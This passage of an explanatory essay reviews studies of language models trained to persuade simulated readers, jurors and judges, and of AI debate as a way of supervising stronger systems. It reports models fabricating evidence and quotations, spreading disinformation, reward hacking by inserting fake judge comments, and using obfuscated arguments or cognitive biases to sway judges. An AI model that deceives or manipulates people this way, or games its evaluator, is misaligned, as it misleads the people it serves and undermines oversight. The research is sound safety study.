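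The side effects also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The gains in win rate were similar to those before or larger. Misleading sales claims and populist language again increased, by 18% and 19% on average. But disinformation in speeches did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. Disinformation in posts fell in three of the four training runs and rose by 77% in the other.

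This weakens the idea that competition reliably produces the same bad behaviour. It fits the looser possibility raised by the political adverts, that selection usually produces messages that exploit something in their audience, but not always the same thing.

### Readers who reward listening

A simulated reader can also be built to resist pressure. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave each reader a hidden reason for resisting, such as a firm belief or a dislike of being told what to do. Each reader's instructions made it more resistant when the persuader was pushy, and immune to any strategy the persuader kept repeating without progress.

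After each turn, the researchers measured how strongly the reader model leaned towards "yes" on three questions: whether the persuader understood its worries, whether the persuader was persuasive, and whether it had become more open to the proposal. They rewarded the persuader for moving these answers towards "yes" and for getting agreement at the end. The trained model, which started from Qwen3-4B, won full agreement in 52.5% of test conversations, compared with 25.8% for the best untrained model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

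The trained persuader began about 80% of its conversations with an open question about the reader's concerns, then moved on to concrete plans and requests for a decision. Many people would consider this a good way to persuade someone. The result doesn't show that pressure fails with people, because the researchers had instructed the simulated readers to penalize it. They also did not measure manipulation, and a model that knows a person's worries can either address them or exploit them.

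Their experiment includes a small example of Goodhart's law. The best model trained with double weight on the three questions made readers feel just as favourable as the successful model had, but it won full agreement only 30.0% of the time, even less than the 35.8% for a model rewarded only for outcomes. Similarly, a charity that rewarded its chatbot mainly for making visitors feel understood could improve how visitors feel but receive fewer donations.

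Cheng and colleagues simulated some jurors who followed Bayes' rule and others who clung to their starting beliefs or gave evidence the wrong weight. In one of their models, the juror raises the strength of the evidence to a power β. With β at 1, the juror follows Bayes' rule, so evidence that is 9 times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if the defendant is innocent raises the juror's belief in guilt from 50% to 90%. With β at 0.5, the juror treats the same evidence as only 3 times as likely and reaches 75%. With β at 1.5, the juror treats it as 27 times as likely and reaches 96%.

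Small models trained against varied jurors changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than models trained only against Bayesian jurors. The advantage held even when the audience was GPT-5-mini. Practice with imperfect reasoners therefore helped, but it is unclear from the size of the gain whether the models learned to explain evidence better or to exploit errors.

This method could test more directly than the prosecutor experiment whether optimizing for persuasion selects for exploiting biases. Researchers could fix the facts, give one group of jurors a known bias, and check whether training produces messages that work only on that group.

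### Would people react the same way?

The main objection to all these studies is that a model playing a juror may fall for things that a person would not. There is good evidence for this. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 with a "naive" persuader that only repeated that a statement was true or false. The naive persuader moved ordinary simulated readers further than GPT-5 did. On the statement that governments should have the right to censor the internet, GPT-5 raised one reader's agreement with its side from 2.7% to 3.0%, while repetition raised it to 92%.

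The naive persuader, which just repeats a sentence, ranked second out of six with one kind of language-model reader and first with another, ahead of several leading models. It came last with a reader the researchers built to keep an explicit record of related beliefs and update it by fixed rules. The researchers did not test repetition on people, so its failure with people is an assumption, but it would be surprising if it worked better than GPT-5's arguments.

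If the juror in the prosecutor experiment had the same weakness, announcing a 90% probability of guilt would work much better on it than on a human. Belief coercion might then be more a way to exploit language models than people. The juror was told to ignore mere rhetoric, which may have protected it somewhat.

Other tests suggest that models give in easily. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, a 2025 study, had persuaders argue with GPT-4o about its answers to exam questions. After three rounds of misleading arguments, GPT-4o had abandoned about half of its correct answers, and its accuracy had dropped from 56% to 27%. Arguments for the right answer raised its accuracy to 94%. GPT-4o is an old model now, but the simulated audience in *Moloch's Bargain* was a smaller version of it.

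The simulated audiences in the training studies all played a role, which may add to the problem. Chen and colleagues asked eight models to judge real replies on ChangeMyView, both by playing the person who had posted and by predicting that person's reaction. All eight accepted more replies when playing the poster. For Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, wrongly accepted replies made up 37.6% of all judgements when it played the poster and 8.6% when it predicted the poster's reaction.

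Simulated readers can also be too hard to persuade. Replies to ChangeMyView that relied on emotion alone changed people's minds 42% of the time, while the models accepted only 24% of them. The gap is uncertain because there were only about 60 such replies, but if it is real, a persuader trained on models would learn too little about emotional appeals and too much about sounding authoritative. A study that found no rise in emotional manipulation under these conditions would therefore not be very reassuring about persuaders trained on people.

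Moore and colleagues found that about half of the participants who talked with GPT-5 hardly changed their beliefs, while the others changed theirs a lot early on and then partly drifted back. A language model rated conversations produced by the researchers' rule-based simulated reader 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real conversations and 65 for those produced by an ordinary simulated reader. However, the rule-based reader was only slightly more accurate than the ordinary one at reproducing the belief changes of particular people.

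El and Zou ran the main direct test on people in these training studies. They showed 38 people pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one written after it had learned from simulated customers. People preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. So at least some of what a model learns from a simulated audience can carry over to people.

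That check is less conclusive than its reported odds of about 1 in 6,000 suggest. The calculation treats the 925 choices as independent, but they concern only 49 products, and 19 people judged each pair. If people tended to agree about which description of a product was better, the true uncertainty would be considerably larger. Also, at the rate found in the main test, only one or two of the 49 trained descriptions would have contained a misleading claim. The check therefore supports the gain in appeal but provides almost no evidence about whether deception helped.

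Experiments with human participants give mixed evidence on whether the prosecutors' fabrications would persuade people. Telling a model to fabricate produced no detectable gain in persuasion on ordinary policy questions, but it helped a lot with conspiracy theories, where true evidence is scarce. A prosecutor with a fixed list of facts and a stubborn juror is closer to the second case. However, the conspiracy experiments used a capable model that invented plausible evidence, while the small prosecutor models offered a surveillance video in a historical trial, which human jurors might have found ridiculous.

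Wei and colleagues got similar results when DeepSeek-V4-Flash played the juror, and the trained models also made more things up when selling houses or giving nutrition advice. The behaviour is therefore unlikely to depend on one juror model's quirks, but both jurors were language models. A more useful test would be to show people arguments from several stages of training, without promising them that the evidence is true. If their belief rose and then fell while the simulated juror's kept rising, the later gains would mostly have come from weaknesses in the simulation. If both kept rising, the made-up claims would be a danger to human readers too.

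El and Zou point out that people may come to rely on AI assistants to shop for them. A seller's model would then be writing for another model, so a simulated customer would be realistic. Tactics that work only on language models, such as repeating a claim until the model accepts it, would become practical ways to sell things.

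## Persuaders trained against an opponent

The models playing prosecutors that learned to invent confessions had no defence lawyer to contradict them. Other researchers have given the persuader an opponent, mostly because they hope that debate between AI systems could help people supervise more knowledgeable systems.

These experiments compare *debate* with *consultancy*. In debate, two models argue for different answers to a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge decides whether to accept it. Consultancy is more like an ordinary advert. Both set-ups reward a model for convincing the judge, so comparing them shows the effect of adding an opponent.

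### Why a lie should be harder to defend

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) based their proposal in *AI safety via debate* on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In one of their examples, a debater who gives a false count of the primes below a million must also give a false count for the lower or upper half of that range. The opponent says which half is wrong, the debater must split that half again, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. A judge who could never have counted all the primes only has to check that number.

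They also ran a small test in which an image classifier had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. That fell to 74.4% when the dishonest debater didn't have to commit to one wrong answer in advance.

The argument fails when the rebuttal is harder to follow than the error. Suppose the charity picked villages that had just had their worst year for eye infections, treated them, and reported that infections fell by 40%. Infections would probably have fallen there anyway. But correcting the charity's one-sentence claim takes a paragraph of statistics, and a hurried reader may decide that the critic is quibbling.

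A dishonest debater can also make an *obfuscated argument*, one so tangled that even a capable opponent can't find the flaw. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that the opponent can only guess where the error is, and so has nothing specific to show the judge.

### Two early experiments

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. The persuaders could quote from the story, and software marked which quotes were genuine. For the main comparison, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument and a model picked the most persuasive.

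| Judge | Accuracy with no help | With a consultant | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also varied selection strength, which few persuasion experiments do. With model judges, using the same metric to pick from more candidates made judgements more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancy. They suggest that the consultants, which had been through safety training, started out bad at defending wrong answers and so had more room to improve through selection.

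Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) report in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that the judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, which may have exaggerated the contrast between debate and consultancy. They trained a less agreeable judge, then trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates and another to succeed as a consultant. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Consultancy training made the consultant more convincing but had no clear effect on the judge's accuracy.

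Over training, the debater came to quote almost twice as much of the story, while the consultant came to quote 70% less, although the consultant's trend was barely significant. In the consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material repeated its first. The debater's success carried over almost perfectly to a judge it hadn't trained against. The consultant's carried over much less well, probably because it had learned what worked on one particular judge.

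The debaters' replies to each other seem to have contributed surprisingly little. The judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant, 75% with two consultants who argued opposite sides without seeing each other's speeches, and 77% with a full debate. The judge was as accurate after one round of debate, in which nobody could reply, as after two. Most of the benefit came from reading both cases, which is encouraging because real audiences may see two opposing adverts but rarely a proper exchange.

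Other early results were less favourable. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that one or two rounds of debate between people did not significantly help judges on similar questions. By contrast, *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) reports that selecting debating instructions in a tournament that discarded the worse half in each generation generalised better than selecting for correct answers.

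### Training against a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, which selects much more strongly. A model solved mathematics problems and earned a reward when a weaker model judged its answer correct. In some runs, a second copy of the model earned a reward for convincing the judge that the answer was wrong.

Without a critic, the solver learned to use authoritative language and to insert fake comments from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, the solver did not learn to impersonate the judge, and accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level.

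But nobody answered the critic's arguments. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this but left too little room to explain subtle errors. Telling the critic to concede when the solution was correct had little lasting effect, since it got no reward for conceding. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem.

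Giving the solver a chance to reply improved the weakened judge's accuracy. But the critic behaved much as before, even though the solver could now expose its made-up claims. The solver also resorted to crude tactics, filling its reply with capital letters and accusations.

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment measured how a critic changes the effect of selecting for persuasiveness, at several selection strengths. On ten programming questions, picking whichever of up to 20 candidate solutions best convinced the judge raised the approval rate but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. Also selecting the critic's most effective critiques made no clear difference. On a set of visual puzzles, however, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic, so a persuader without an opponent doesn't always become less truthful.

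A critic also has to know more than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate beat consultancy for three of five model pairings, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. The benefit was largest where the critic was much better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### People as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged claims about little-known scientific developments, such as mirror life. About half of them started with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after others talked with a single consultant. However, the debate group started with lower accuracy, and each group had only 80 to 90 people,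 so the difference between the two final scores could be due to chance.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested claims about COVID-19, which are closer to politics. People judged the claims more accurately with debate than with a single adviser, even when they had strong prior beliefs. This partly addresses Irving and colleagues' worry that people might simply believe whatever they want to hear.

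Carro and colleagues got mixed results with model judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 a false belief about the topic, debate lowered its accuracy from 13% to 8%.

*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) set up a less equal contest. One model was instructed to explain the right answer neutrally, without persuasive techniques, while another defended a falsehood forcefully and emotionally. A model judge then chose between them. The design measures how well a judge resists a confident tone, but it can't show which side would win if the truthful model could also argue or point out its opponent's tactics.

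In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested specific persuasion techniques on people. They had models debate who was guilty in four detective stories, then rewrote one side's speeches to use anchoring, logical fallacies, jargon or extra length. They kept a rewritten debate only if it shifted at least one of six model judges towards the altered side and none away from it, which is a mild form of selection. Each of 369 participants read one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

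The rewriting moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). That figure combines debates where the altered side accused the real culprit and debates where it accused an innocent suspect. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was significant on its own. Lengthening the speeches had the largest estimated effect, but the longer speeches also contained an extra reason, so part of that effect may have been legitimate.

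This is good evidence that levers can still work when people hear both sides. It is weaker evidence about whether they work after a rebuttal, because the researchers left the other side's speeches unchanged and nobody pointed out the jargon or the fallacies. Participants who correctly identified the altered side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Noticing the technique may have protected them, but the researchers asked about it after the verdict, and people may look harder for tricks in a case they have already rejected.

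### Which levers survive a reply

When an opponent can reply, a persuasive tactic is only as useful as the effect that remains after the reply. An invented statistic loses most of its effect if the opponent can show that it is false. It may even hurt the speaker's case, as in the conspiracy experiments, where belief fell below its starting level after a second model corrected the first. Other tactics may work even when the audience knows about them. Readers can agree with an opponent that a photograph of a sad child is not evidence about a treatment and still feel sorry for the child.

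Suppose the charity has three appeals. The first cites an invented cure rate, which raises support by 6 points if nobody replies but lowers it by 2 if a critic exposes the invention. The second uses the photograph, which raises support by 4 points alone and 3.5 after a reply. The third reports a real trial and raises support by 3 points either way. Selecting for the largest gain picks the invented cure rate when there is no critic and the photograph when there is one. Adding the critic eliminates the lie, but the winning appeal still relies on a cognitive bias.

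The laboratory studies suggest that warnings weaken some persuasive techniques more than others, since a warning reduced the effect of rhyme but had no detectable influence on the effect of repetition. Nobody seems to have trained persuaders against an opponent who points out each technique and then counted which ones the persuaders still used.

The rise in judges' accuracy is compatible with both debaters using more levers than before, because levers can cancel out. In the accuracy tests by Khan and by Arnesen, each debater faced a copy of itself. If both copies use an equally confident tone, the tone favours neither side and the better evidence decides the result. The experiments do show that an opponent weakens the link between stronger selection and false conclusions. That counts against the strong version of the bias-exploitation thesis for debates between equals, but much less against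 the middle version.

### From quizzes to politics and advertising

Debate works well for questions with known answers. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) contrasts solving equations with choosing between two immigration policies, where misleading arguments may let a compelling lie win. Policy disputes are partly about values, and quoting a source cannot show that one side has weighed those values wrongly.

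In the experiments on stories, the judges' accuracy also depended largely on checkable evidence. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only arguments, model judges became less accurate, because the dishonest side could lie more easily. Voters can look up a politician's record, but they don't have software that marks the genuine quotes in an advert, as the judges did for the debates.

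The largest difference is that people outside an experiment often hear one side at a time. In the one-sided conversations in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, models persuaded unsure people of falsehoods as easily as of truths. Falsehoods were less persuasive only to people already confident of the right answer. Message tests are usually one-sided too, even in a contested election. Swayable's respondents, for example, gave their answers before any opponent could reply.

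A campaign could show each draft together with the best available rebuttal and measure attitudes after both, but it has little reason to do so unless many voters will hear the rebuttal. If a fifth of the charity's readers hear the critic's rebuttal, the invented cure rate still gains 4.4 points on average, compared with 3.9 for the photograph and 3 for the real trial. The photograph gains more than the invented cure rate only when at least about 27% of readers hear the rebuttal, and the real trial never gains the most, however many readers hear it.
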